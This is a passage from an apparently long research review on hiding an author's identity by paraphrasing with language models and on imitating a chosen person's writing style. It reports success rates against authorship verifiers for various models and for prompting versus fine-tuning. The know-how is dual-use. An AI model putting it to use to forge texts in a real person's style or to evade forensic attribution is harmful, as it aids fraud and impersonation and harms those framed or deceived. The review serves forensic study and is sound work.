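| Fan fiction, Mistral, plain instruction | 23% | 76.6 | 42.2 | 73.0 |
| Fan fiction, Mistral, second instruction | 83% | 70.9 | 44.1 | 76.6 |
| Fan fiction, Mistral, third instruction | 50% | 66.9 | 40.2 | 75.2 |
| Fan fiction, Mistral, fourth instruction | 57% | 67.3 | 36.8 | 69.5 |
| Fan fiction, DIPPER | 80% | 77.1 | 52.6 | 77.0 |
| Tweets, DIPPER | 54% | 75.7 | 49.0 | 75.2 |
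| Tweets, Mistral, plain instruction | 90% | 63.5 | 26.0 | 62.9 |
| Tweets, Mistral, second instruction | 92% | 67.3 | 20.7 | 63.4 |
| Tweets, Mistral, fourth instruction | 92% | 71.7 | 29.4 | 65.1 |

Paraphrasing's success rate against authorship verification ranges from 6% to 92%, depending on the rewriter and the kind of text. The same model, given the same plain instruction, succeeded on 23% of the fan fiction and 90% of the tweets. DIPPER did better on the fan fiction (80%) than on the tweets (54%).

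Alperin and colleagues write that the successful rewrites preserved meaning and coherence. The results on tweets give some reason to doubt this, because Mistral's high success rates came with clearly lower BERTScores than DIPPER's. On fan fiction, the scores show little pattern. PEGASUS has the highest BLEU and the lowest ROUGE, which is odd because both measure shared wording. Alperin and colleagues also say DIPPER scored best on all three measures, but PEGASUS is ahead on two in their own figures.

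In the original example sentence, Harry Potter confronts Voldemort, the Dark Lord, at Hogwarts, and a burst of light engulfs Voldemort and his followers, the Death Eaters, who vanish. DIPPER's version drops only the word "bravely". In PEGASUS's version, which omits the Death Eaters, the light "made them disappear", and "them" seems to mean Harry and the Dark Lord. The instruction that worked best on fan fiction lost the most content. Its version omits both the light and the Death Eaters, and Harry fights the Dark Lord, "causing the enemy's demise", which turns an unexplained disappearance into a killing by Harry.

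One sentence can't show how often this happens, but it shows that an average similarity score can hide such a change. The change is a matter of taste in a story, but in a complaint about an employer, changing who did what could make a true allegation false.

Every rewrite also corrected the original's misspelling of "their" as "there". Translation software sometimes left such errors in, so this is an advantage for an author trying to hide.

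In a further test on the fan fiction, Alperin and colleagues paraphrased randomly chosen portions of each text. The verifier's performance began to drop only when they had changed about 50% to 60% of the document. That is far more than the 14 changes per 1,000 words in the early estimate for the *Federalist Papers*, and it fits the view that style is spread throughout a text. Paraphrasing so much also makes changes in meaning harder to avoid, because a writer can check a few altered phrases more easily than half a document.

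### Why some authors stay recognizable

An average success rate is of limited use to someone who needs to know whether their own style will be hidden. Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025) therefore looked at authors one by one in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*. They chose ten Yelp reviewers, ten IMDb film reviewers and five bloggers, and trained separate verifiers for each. GPT-4 and the much smaller LLaMA-3.1 8B then paraphrased the test texts to hide the author.

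They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of an author's texts that the verifier finds with the share of its matches that are correct; a perfect score is 1. Their neural verifier's average F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.63 after GPT-4's rewriting and to 0.50 after LLaMA's. The effect varied widely between authors. After LLaMA's rewriting, one film reviewer's score dropped from 0.99 to 0.02, while another's dropped only from 0.98 to 0.84. A third reviewer's score stayed at 0.98 after GPT-4's rewriting.

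Shokri and colleagues describe this as a split between authors for whom the method works and those for whom it fails. A statistical test for two clusters supports that description for LLaMA but not for GPT-4, whose results vary widely without forming clear groups. LLaMA's greater success may also have come with some loss of meaning, which the researchers did not measure for either model.

Their explanation is that a general paraphrase makes roughly the same kinds of change for everyone, while different features identify each author. A paraphrase that evens out sentence length does little to hide someone whose verifier relies on dashes. They therefore identified the feature that contributed most to recognizing each author and had the models change that feature. GPT-4 succeeded for 22 of the 25 authors and LLaMA for 21.

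The benefit was modest. Against a verifier that used measured features, paraphrasing with GPT-4 lowered the average score from 0.42 to 0.40 on Yelp, from 0.58 to 0.51 on IMDb and from 0.68 to 0.55 on the blogs. LLaMA's rewrites of the film reviews were slightly easier to recognize than the originals. Some individual scores differ between the paper's tables, so the small differences deserve little weight. Changing a single habit may not be enough to hide an author. One film reviewer's most telling feature was frequent use of the word "example". GPT-4 reduced it, but the neural verifier's score only fell from 0.93 to 0.92, evidently because other habits were enough to identify the reviewer.

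Content can also identify people, and current models are good at using it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates, so they had to rely on what they had learned about the writer in training. The researchers then had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to make the author's style less identifiable, and asked again.

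| Texts | Model naming the author | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon | 41% | 15–16% |
| Published peer reviews | Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon | 21–24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
| Reddit comments | Gemini 4 Argon | 10% | 7% |
| Stories | Gemini 4 Argon | 19% | 16% |
| Research papers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 31% |

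With no list to choose from, a random guess would almost never be right, so 15% is a serious failure of anonymity. The largest improvement, on the private reviews, is based on only six reviewers. The table also leaves out the study's strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, which named more authors than the other models on every kind of text. Desai and colleagues did not test it on the rewrites, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

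Other tests in the study help explain why paraphrasing barely helped to hide who wrote the papers and stories. Opus 5.5 could name an author of 12% of one set of papers from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 80% of the published reviews in which reviewers cited their own work, compared with 17% of the rest. A paraphrase that keeps the content also keeps these clues. Famous authors are even harder to hide. Of 34 stories whose authors Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it named 32 authors before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

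### Hiding a style and putting it back

A second model might be able to restore a style that the first has hidden. In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025) tested four commercial models as obfuscators, imitators and verifiers, using speeches by US presidents, Quora posts, and essays by ordinary people. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best obfuscator and the best verifier, with 89% of its verdicts correct, while GPT-4o-mini was the best imitator. The models known for stronger reasoning were generally better at hiding a style than at copying one.

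The researchers then alternated the two tasks for five rounds, with each model working on the previous model's output. Verification accuracy rose after imitation and fell after obfuscation. The rises got smaller as errors accumulated, and on the Quora posts and essays the imitator lost most of its success after the first round. Giving the models background information about the author, such as a name or field of study, made the text easier to link to its author, especially for the presidents.

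Nguyen and colleagues conclude that obfuscation usually beats imitation, but part of its advantage comes from damage to the text. Over the rounds, the presidents' speeches lost their original subjects, such as elections, war and jobs, and became generic and repetitive. The study mainly measured hiding by how far a text's vocabulary and predictability moved from the original's, and nonsense would score well on both. No human readers judged whether the speeches still said anything worthwhile.

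An imitator that works from a suspect's writing can put the suspect's style into anybody's text. If the partial recoveries led an investigator to use one to "undo" a disguise, a match with the suspect would be evidence about the imitator's skill and wouldn't show who wrote the original.

### Traces and retraining

Someone who cannot identify the author of an obfuscated text may still be able to tell that it was obfuscated. In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) studied this with three older programs: the sentence simplifier, the averaging program and Mutant-X. They used language models to calculate how likely each word was in its context, and trained classifiers on the results. Clumsy substitutions produce unlikely words, so obfuscated text reads less smoothly than human writing. The best of 160 detector designs reached an average F1 of 0.87 at separating obfuscated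 documents from untouched ones.

Modern paraphrase has largely removed that clue. A language model's output consists mostly of words to which language models assign high probability, so a rewrite may now stand out for being too predictable. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares 45,000 human-written and machine-generated texts with 273,420 human texts that three models had edited. Editing left measurable traces, but they differed from the traces in text that a model wrote from scratch. A detector trained only on fully generated text may therefore rely on the wrong signs when it checks edited text.

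Current general-purpose models recognize machine-written prose better than some specialized tools. Desai and colleagues tested both on documents in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose. Fable 5.2 recognized the prose as machine-written in 81% of cases, and ProseLens, a trained detector, in 48%. The test was demanding because it counted even very light edits. In one collection, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. But these were general rewriting and polishing tasks, and a model used to hide an author may leave different traces.

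An investigator learns little from detecting a rewrite if rewriting is common. When Desai and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 1,559 recently published peer reviews, it flagged 770 as AI-generated. The models could name the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those. Finding traces of a language model in an anonymous letter hardly narrows the list of suspects if half of them use one for everyday writing, though it might narrow the list a great deal in a workplace where only one person does.

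The other reply is to retrain the attribution software. An analyst could pass each candidate's known writing through the models that the anonymous author is likely to have used, and train a classifier on the output. The classifier would then learn which differences between authors survive rewriting, such as how much detail they give or the order in which they make their points. There is a limit to what this can achieve. If $A$ is the author, $X$ the original text and $Y$ the rewrite, and the rewriter sees only the text, then

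$$I(A;Y) \le I(A;X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A rewrite can't contain more information about its author than the original did, and no training can recover what the rewriter has deleted.

The inequality doesn't determine how much information remains. The pooled blog posts give a rough minimum, because LUAR, which Malik and Awan had trained only on original writing, reached about 50% accuracy among 20 authors. Alperin and colleagues and Shokri and colleagues also tested verifiers that had not been trained on rewrites. Their success rates therefore apply to an analyst who is unprepared for paraphrase, and a prepared one could do better. How much better is still unknown, including for current models. The naming tests by Desai and colleagues are the nearest substitute for a test of a prepared analyst, because today's models are trained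 on a web that contains much machine-written text. However, nobody trained those models specifically to recognize authors through a paraphrase.

The inequality doesn't cover methods that adapt to the author, because the rewriter then uses information about the author beyond what is in the text. If a program always adds dashes for one person and removes them for another, a retrained classifier could use those changes as clues to who wrote the text.

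### Whose text is it?

All these success rates rest on the assumption that the original writer is still the author after the rewrite. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) question that assumption in *A Ship of Theseus*. The title comes from an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one. They asked the same question about a text that a model paraphrases repeatedly.

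The study used seven collections of text, including news, scientific abstracts, stories and Reddit posts. Each contained versions by human writers and by six language models, and classifiers had to identify the source of each text. Four paraphrasing programs then rewrote each text three times in succession. The best classifier's average F1 was 0.77 on the originals, 0.33 after one paraphrase by ChatGPT, and 0.29 after two more. Nearly all the drop came in the first round, when the style changed a lot and the content much less.

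The researchers then rescored the classifier's answers, counting the paraphraser as the author. By this measure, ChatGPT's first paraphrase reduced the classifier's performance by 6.9% on average, compared with 57.1% under the usual scoring. The drop was smaller because the classifier mostly assigned ChatGPT's paraphrases to ChatGPT, whose style they now had. DIPPER wasn't one of the seven possible sources, and the classifier's errors on its paraphrases were spread more evenly across the seven.

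This experiment treated all human writers as a single source, so it doesn't measure how well paraphrase hides one person among others. It does show that the score depends heavily on what the researchers count as a correct answer. This was also true for a detector that only had to separate human from machine text. On news, it scored 0.83 when ChatGPT's paraphrases counted as the original authors' work and 0.60 when they counted as ChatGPT's. On answers from a Reddit forum, the corresponding scores were 0.51 and 0.88.

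Tripto and colleagues argue that the right rule for assigning authorship depends on the purpose. Plagiarism disputes are often about who contributed the ideas, and a paraphrase doesn't change that. If the question is who produced the wording, a thorough paraphrase does change the answer. A third view treats the text as joint work, which seems the most natural description when a person writes a draft, has a model rewrite it and then corrects the model's version.

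An attribution program that changes its answer after a paraphrase isn't always wrong. It may be right to attribute the wording to ChatGPT. A verifier that reports different authors for two texts because a model rewrote one of them may also be right about the wording, though Alperin and colleagues would count that verdict as a successful attack. Neither answer helps an employer who wants to know which employee disclosed the private flights, because the rewrite doesn't change who knew about the flights and decided to report them.

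Desai and colleagues avoid the dilemma by asking for separate verdicts on who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. On documents with human ideas and machine prose, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a human 99% of the time. It did not have to name the person, which is a much harder task.

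## Imitating a person from writing samples in a prompt

To hide an author, a paraphrase only has to stop resembling that author's writing, so its style embedding can fall anywhere outside the author's region. An imitation has to resemble the writing of one chosen person, so its embedding must fall within a small region fixed in advance.

The LUAR distances that Gupta and Ishihara measured between Amazon reviews illustrate the difference between hiding an author and imitating a particular person. On the illustrative bell curves used earlier, two reviews by different people are more than 0.265 apart about 93% of the time. Suppose a program could replace each writer's style with a random stranger's. A verifier with a threshold of 0.265 would fail to link 93% of the results to their real authors, but it would link only 7% to any particular person the user wanted to imitate.

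Mistakes also help to hide an author but weaken an imitation, because a clumsy phrase makes the text less like the writing of the person being hidden or imitated. A language model's own habits have the same effects. They cover up the original writer's style in a paraphrase, but make it harder for the model to write like somebody else.

Research on software authorship describes the same asymmetry. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019) distinguishes "dodging", which means getting code attributed to any other programmer, from impersonating a chosen programmer, and describes impersonation as technically more advanced. In *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification* (2018), which studies compiled programs, even random changes hid the programmer fairly often, but imitating a particular programmer required a directed search. About two-thirds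 of the failed imitations failed because the search found no set of features that both belonged to a real program and produced the intended attribution. Forged prose is similarly constrained, since it has to be readable and say what the forger wants.

The volunteers who imitated Cormac McCarthy by hand in 2009 did better than this suggests, but their task was easier than fooling a verifier. The attribution software chose among at most five candidates, so a passage only had to be closer to McCarthy's writing than to that of a few other people.

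### GPT-4o against six verifiers

Zeng and Nini tested a situation that a forensic linguist might meet, in which a forger has samples of the target's writing and access to a commercial model, but no technical skill. They used emails by 76 Enron employees, text messages and chats by 46 people, and tweets by 60. Such texts often turn up in investigations, including murder cases in which the killer wrote messages as the victim. For each target, they gave GPT-4o samples of that person's writing and a text by somebody else, and asked it to rewrite that text as if the target had written it.

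The experiment used four kinds of prompting. The simplest was a one-sentence request. In another, GPT-4o wrote its own instructions. In the third, it received a role and a checklist of linguistic features. In the fourth, it drafted several plans and versions and voted on the best.

Three of the verifiers were LambdaG, n-gram tracing (which looks for runs of nine characters that two texts share) and a version of the impostors method. Zeng and Nini masked the content words for these three. The other verifiers, LUAR, STAR and AdHominem, were neural networks that read the full text. The researchers calibrated every score as a log-likelihood ratio, so an imitation succeeded if its ratio was positive.

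The large majority of the ratios were negative in all three genres. STAR rejected the imitations most firmly, while AdHominem's ratios were close to zero, which is little evidence either way. Such a result might help a forger whose message would otherwise have been exposed, but it gives an investigator no reason to attribute the message to the target. The verifiers rejected tweets most confidently and emails least. No prompting method was consistently better, and the one-sentence request worked about as well as the drafting and voting.

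Zeng and Nini then compared how often each verifier rejected the imitations with how often it rejected ordinary texts by other people. LambdaG and the impostors method rejected the imitations slightly less often, so GPT-4o did sometimes mislead them. LUAR and STAR rejected the imitations more often in every genre, so a forger would have had a better chance against them with a text that somebody else had written without attempting an imitation.

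The difference was largest on the emails, where the rejection rate rose by 69% for LUAR and by 40% for n-gram tracing. These increases are large partly because both methods did poorly on ordinary emails by other people. No rate can exceed 100%, so LUAR rejected at most 59% of those emails and n-gram tracing at most 71%.

### Too many different words

Why would a verifier find an imitation easier to reject than a stranger's text? Zeng and Nini's explanation is that people repeat themselves and GPT-4o doesn't repeat itself enough. They cut the imitations and the targets' real writing to the same length, and compared them on three measures: the share of words that are different from one another, the size of the text after compression, and entropy. Entropy is

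$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

where $p(w)$ is the share of the text's words that are the word $w$. It is high when a text spreads its words evenly over a large vocabulary. The imitations scored higher than the real writing on all three measures in every genre.

Suppose a reviewer writes "good phone, good price, good screen, good battery". Five of the eight words are distinct (0.625), and the entropy of the word frequencies is 2 bits. A model imitating the reviewer might produce "great phone, fair price, sharp screen, strong battery", in which all eight words are distinct and the entropy is 3 bits. The second version arguably reads better, but it loses the reviewer's habit of repeating "good".

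This is compatible with the earlier point that machine-written prose is predictable, because each word can be likely given the words before it even if the text rarely repeats a word.

The explanation fits LUAR and STAR better than n-gram tracing. LUAR and STAR process every word, so an unusually varied vocabulary may count against a text. N-gram tracing used masked text, and masking turns both versions of the invented review into the same pattern, "ADJECTIVE NOUN" four times. Any variety that made the imitations easier for n-gram tracing to reject must have been in function words or sentence patterns, which Zeng and Nini did not measure separately.

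Another limit is that all the imitations in a genre were rewrites of a single source text. This held the content constant, so that differences between the scores could come only from how well GPT-4o imitated each target. But it also means that each genre's result depends on one text, so the dozens of imitations aren't independent tests. If a source happened to have an unusually varied vocabulary, every rewrite of it would probably look varied too, and the researchers compared the rewrites with the targets' writing rather than with the source. For the tweets and text messages, the source was a string of messages from various contexts, which a forger would be unlikely to choose.

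### The model's own style

Language models can use many different words within each text and still favour the same words from one text to the next. Thompson and Ishihara (2025), in *Unveiling Identity Deception in Cybercrime*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imitate 50 Amazon reviewers. Both models often used a limited set of preferred words and expressions that differed from human usage, though GPT-4 did modestly better.

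*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) used LUAR to measure how much imitations of different people resemble each other. The language model Qwen 3 32B wrote new posts from neutral summaries of posts by 50 bloggers. In one condition, the model received no information about the blogger. In the others, it received sample posts, a written profile of the blogger's style, or sample posts together with measured features and posts by other people that it was to avoid resembling. The table converts LUAR's similarities to cosine distances, and each comparison pools five texts on either side.

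| Texts compared | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Real posts by the same blogger | 0.244 |
| Real posts by different bloggers | 0.374 |
| Generated without information about the blogger, and the blogger's real posts | 0.516 |
| Generated from sample posts (the closest method), and the blogger's real posts | 0.492 |
| Generated posts for different bloggers | 0.142 |
| Generated posts for the same blogger | 0.068 |

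Even the best imitations were further from their targets than the bloggers were from one another. Including writing samples in the prompt closed less than a tenth of the gap between the model's default writing and the blogger's average. Posts generated to imitate two different bloggers were closer to each other than two sets of real posts by the same blogger.

The model did adjust its style to the samples, but only within a narrow range of its own. When Sawant compared generated posts only with other generated posts, LUAR identified which blogger each one was meant to resemble with an AUROC of 0.918. When Sawant compared them with real posts, the AUROC was 0.632. In a smaller test with a second model, GLM-4 32B, every method also produced text that was further from the target's writing than different bloggers' writing was from each other's.

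Sawant also used a language model to judge the imitations, which is a common way to evaluate them. The judge listed five distinctive traits of each blogger's style and checked which of them a text had. Posts written from a style profile had 54% of the traits on average, while the bloggers' own posts had 43%. Since the imitations scored higher than the bloggers' own writing, the test can't be measuring authorship. The imitations probably scored higher because a model writing a profile and a model listing traits pick out the same conspicuous features, so the imitation contains the traits the judge checks for. This is a good reason to distrust claims of successful imitation that rely on a language model's judgment.

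### Copying mistaken for imitation

Gupta and Ishihara tested newer models on Amazon reviews. From 2,144 reviewers, they chose the 100 whose reviews were most consistent in style. They gave each model three reviews by one person and asked for a review of a product in a category the three didn't cover. Using two sets of samples and two prompts per person, they generated 400 reviews per model and 2,400 in all. One prompt was minimal, and the other added guidance on style and told the model not to copy. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the samples was below LUAR's threshold of 0.2648.

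They also counted sentences in the new reviews that exactly matched a sentence in the samples. For comparison, they counted exact matches between each person's own two sets of reviews.

| Source of the text | Success, minimal prompt | Success, detailed prompt | Exact matches, minimal prompt | Exact matches, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 | 17 |
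| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| The reviewers themselves | – | – | 58 | – |

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time across the two prompts, and no other model exceeded 2.5%. The bell curves suggest that about 7% of ordinary reviews by strangers would pass the same threshold. If so, the other five models did worse than people who weren't trying to imitate anybody. The comparison is rough because the bell curves describe all the reviewers, while those chosen as targets were unusually consistent.

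Gemini's exact copying of sentences changes the meaning of its result. The 100 reviewers together repeated 58 of their own sentences from one set of reviews to the other. Gemini reused about twelve times as many, an average of at least three per review, and kept copying when the prompt told it not to.

Gupta and Ishihara found the same pattern in shorter phrases. They scored each pair of sentences by dividing the number of distinct three-word sequences the sentences shared by the total number of distinct sequences across both. For example, one reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". The two sentences share five of ten distinct sequences, so they score 0.5. The highest scores for each person averaged above 0.9 for Gemini's text, compared with 0.33 for the reviewers' own repetitions.

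When a generated text copies sentences from the samples, a verifier that matches it to the target is partly right, because the target did write those sentences. But copying someone's sentences is different from writing new ones in their style. Copying works in product reviews because a remark such as "I would buy this again" suits almost any product. Someone forging a confession or a payment order is unlikely to find the crucial sentence among the target's old messages. An investigator who has the same samples can also search them for identical sentences and find copying that a similarity score doesn't show.

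Gupta and Ishihara conclude that copying largely explains Gemini's lead. They did not rescore the reviews without the copied sentences, so nobody knows how much of the 32.5% would remain. Gemini was also the only model whose imitations came closer to the target when the new review shared more words with the samples, which supports their conclusion.

A good imitation includes some repetition, because people reuse favourite phrases. The other five models reproduced the target's sentences less often than the reviewers repeated their own. Telling a model not to copy may suppress part of the style along with the plagiarism. Grok's exact matches fell from 38 to 2 under the detailed prompt, and its few successes disappeared. However, DeepSeek copied about as much as Grok had at first and never succeeded.

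Each model's own style also remained detectable. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier on counts of words and word pairs to identify which of the six models wrote a review, or whether a person did. It was right 87% of the time and recognized more than 95% of the human reviews. It did worst on Gemini's reviews, which it most often mistook for human writing, as one would expect of text that includes sentences written by people.

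### Who is easier to imitate

More consistent writers were easier to imitate, even among these 100 people, who were chosen for their consistency. Gupta and Ishihara correlated the spread of each person's reviews with the average distance of the imitations. For five of the models, a wider spread went with worse imitations, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.66. For DeepSeek, the correlation was 0.23, which was not statistically significant.

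A plausible reason is that consistent samples make the writer's habits easier to identify. If all three reviews open with a complaint and then relent, a model can infer that the reviewer usually does this, but if only one does, the pattern could be either a habit or a response to that particular product.

Part of the correlation comes from the way the researchers measured success. Let $g$ be the embedding of the imitation and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the embeddings of the samples, all scaled to length one. The average cosine distance from the imitation to the samples is then

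$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(g,x_i) = \frac{1}{2}\lVert g-\bar{x}\rVert^2 + \frac{n-1}{2n}\,\bar{d}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the sample embeddings and $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between two samples. The first term depends on how close the imitation comes to the centre of the person's style. The second doesn't depend on the imitation at all, and it is larger for inconsistent writers. With three samples it equals $\bar{d}/3$. Among the 100 reviewers, $\bar{d}$ ranged from about 0.09 to 0.15, so this term adds roughly 0.02 more to the distance for the least consistent reviewer than for the most consistent. That is small beside the gap between most imitations and the threshold, but a rank correlation can pick up small differences. Gupta and Ishihara acknowledge that measures taken from the same embedding can be correlated partly by construction.

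The distinctiveness of a person's style did not predict how successfully models imitated it. Distinctiveness was measured as the distance from the person's average style to the nearest other people in the group. The correlations were weak, differed in direction between models, and were never statistically significant.

This makes sense because an imitation succeeded if it came within a fixed distance of the target, however far away other people were. Success should depend on how far the target is from the model's default style, and someone can be unlike other reviewers without being especially far from GPT 5.2. The effects of an unusual style may also cancel out, because its habits are easy to notice but hard to keep up for a whole review. Distinctiveness would probably matter more in attribution, where even a rough imitation of an eccentric writer may be closer to that writer than to any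 other candidate.

These results suggest that the 32.5% overstates what Gemini would achieve against ordinary writers, since all the targets were unusually consistent. An analyst could also use that consistency to set a stricter threshold for these reviewers than the test's 0.2648, because their own texts were only 0.131 apart on average, compared with 0.197 for same-author pairs in general.

### Genre and borrowed content

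Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, got more favourable results for some genres. (This is a different Wang from the one who replicated the disguise experiment.) They had six models imitate 400 writers of news articles, emails, forum posts or blogs. Each model received a summary of a text the person had written and five samples of that person's other writing, and had to write the summarised text in the person's style. In a control condition, four of the models received only the summary.

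The researchers used verifiers to compare each generated text with the original text that the summary was based on. They also used attribution programs and counted how often the programs ranked the target among the five most likely candidates. The table shows averages across the four models they tested both ways.

| Genre and number of authors | Verifier match, summary only | Verifier match, with samples | In top five, summary only | In top five, with samples | In top five, real texts |
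|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 50 | 94% | 96% | 86% | 90% | 95% |
| Email, 150 | 85% | 96% | 28% | 60% | 80% |
| Forums, 100 | 53% | 61% | 19% | 30% | 90% |
| Blogs, 100 | 9% | 19% | 18% | 40% | 96% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate people in structured genres such as news and email but struggle with informal writing. The control condition weakens this conclusion for news. In that condition, the models matched the journalist 94% of the time without having seen any of the journalist's writing, so they can't have been imitating the journalist's style. The generated article and the original reported the same events, and Wang and colleagues themselves say that content explains much of the control condition's success in attribution.

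The samples made the most difference to emails, where they raised the top-five rate from 28% to 60%. They also more than doubled the rate for blogs, but only to 40%, far below the 96% for real posts. The bloggers in Sawant's test showed much the same pattern, with a clear response to the samples but a poor final result.

The verifiers accepted 96% of these imitated emails, while Zeng and Nini's verifiers rejected most of their imitations, even though both studies used the Enron collection and GPT-4o. Differences in content probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recreate an email that the target really had written, about the target's own business. Zeng and Nini had it rewrite somebody else's email, after removing signatures and routine greetings. Zeng and Nini also used established forensic methods, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their own neural verifiers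 on the same kind of text.

Real forgery falls between the two designs. A forger who knows the target can write about plausible subjects, and software that relies on topic may accept the result as the target's. But the forger's message is new, so the investigator has no genuine version to compare it with.

Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples from two to ten and found little change on any of their measures. Imitations were less successful when the samples were on the same subject as the new text than when they were chosen at random. For emails, the top-five rate was 69% with random samples and 36% with same-subject ones, in a smaller test with three models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow selection shows less of the person's range. The number and relevance of the samples don't seem to be what limited the imitations, which fits Zeng and Nini's finding that elaborate prompting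 brought no consistent gain.

An imitation that the attribution programs accepted could still look machine-written. GPTZero, a commercial machine-text detector, classified fewer than 55% of the imitations as human-written in every condition, and often fewer than 20%.

Famous writers are a separate case, because a model may have been trained on their work. In *Beyond the surface*, Mikros (2025) had GPT-4o imitate Ernest Hemingway and Mary Shelley, with and without samples in the prompt. With such writers, it is hard to tell how much of the imitation comes from the samples and how much from training, so those results are weak evidence of how well a model can imitate a private individual.

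### Models released since January 2026

The newest models in these imitation tests are the six that Gupta and Ishihara used in December 2025 and January 2026. Zeng and Nini used only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the other studies used models from 2025 or earlier. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4. All of them relied on prompts alone, and researchers have reported higher success rates with more elaborate methods.

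The closest evidence on newer models comes from Desai and colleagues, who studied how recognizable a model's ordinary prose is. They collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models released between September 2024 and October 2026. Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identified the right company for at least 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Recent models therefore still have a default style that an imitation would have to overcome. But the models that wrote the texts hadn't been asked to imitate a particular person, so the study doesn't show how well they can suppress that style.

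In the same study, Fable 5.2 named the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year, without being given other samples of their writing. This is a reason to expect better imitations, since a model that knows a person's writing this well may not need samples in the prompt to imitate it. But recognizing a style and producing it are different skills, and in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the best verifier was not the best imitator.

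## Imitating a person with a trained model or a pipeline

Prompting leaves the model's own tendencies in place. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on a small collection of one person's writing. A pipeline splits the imitation into steps, such as retrieving suitable passages, describing their style and then rewriting a text. Studies of these methods report much higher success rates, some above 70%, but they measure success in different ways.

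### What training can capture

Fine-tuning adjusts the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words, so that the words the person really wrote become more probable. It reduces the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the $t$-th of the $T$ words in the person's texts and $p$ is the model's probability for it. With unlimited text, the loss would be lowest when the model used each word in each context exactly as often as the person does.

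Suppose a writer uses "which" in 30% of the places where "which" or "that" would fit, and the model uses it in 5%. The model's average loss in those places is 0.93. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model also uses "which" 30% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model towards the writer's frequency, even for words that nobody would think to mention when describing the writer's style. Samples in a prompt may contain the same evidence, but the model's output may not reflect it.

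Training can also draw on far more text than prompting, which matters for rare habits. If someone uses a construction once per 1,000 words on average, there is a 29% chance that five 250-word samples won't contain it. A collection of 250 posts of 100 words each would contain about 25 examples. Longer prompts don't seem to close this gap. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with up to 20 excerpts per author in the prompt, in which the imitations were best with five.

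The same principle can identify authors. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a small model from scratch on all but one of an author's books and measuring how well it predicts the remaining one. LambdaG also scores a text by how well a model of the suspect's writing predicts it. A model fine-tuned on one person's writing learns to produce roughly the kind of text that these methods would attribute to that person, so its output should be a harder test for them than a prompted model's.

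With limited text, however, a model can also reduce the loss by memorising. Suppose the words "back from the dentist and" occur once in a person's posts, followed by "starving". The loss on those posts is lowest when the model always writes "starving" there, though the person may never do so again. Learning the particular texts instead of the habits they share is called overfitting. Developers usually check for it by measuring the loss on texts they kept out of training, because that loss starts to rise as the model memorises.

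Memorised phrases make an imitation look better than it is, as Gemini's copied sentences did. They also repeat the person's usual subjects, which can mislead a verifier that relies on topic. The problem is worst if the verifier compares the imitation with the texts the model trained on. Published authors pose a further difficulty, because *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on an author's books can make a model reproduce long passages it had already memorised.

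### A choice among five

In *Are You Robert or RoBERTa?*, Jones, Nurse and Li (2022) ran what they believe was the first test of whether a language model could write new posts that attribution software would assign to a chosen person. They picked 100 bloggers and 100 Twitter users at random and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2, a model from 2019, for each person on 50 to 250 of their posts. Each tuned model then wrote 100 posts with no set topic. They discarded exact copies and anything under five words. The remaining blog posts averaged about 100 words and the tweets about 14.

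They trained attribution programs on 300 genuine posts per person and had them choose among five candidates. On the blogs, a random forest and the neural network BERT attributed the imitations to their targets with F1 scores above 0.8. (F1 here is close to the share of imitations attributed to the target.) A support vector machine scored only about 0.4 on the same imitations, although it had done nearly as well as the random forest on genuine posts. The random forest and BERT both scored lower on the tweets.

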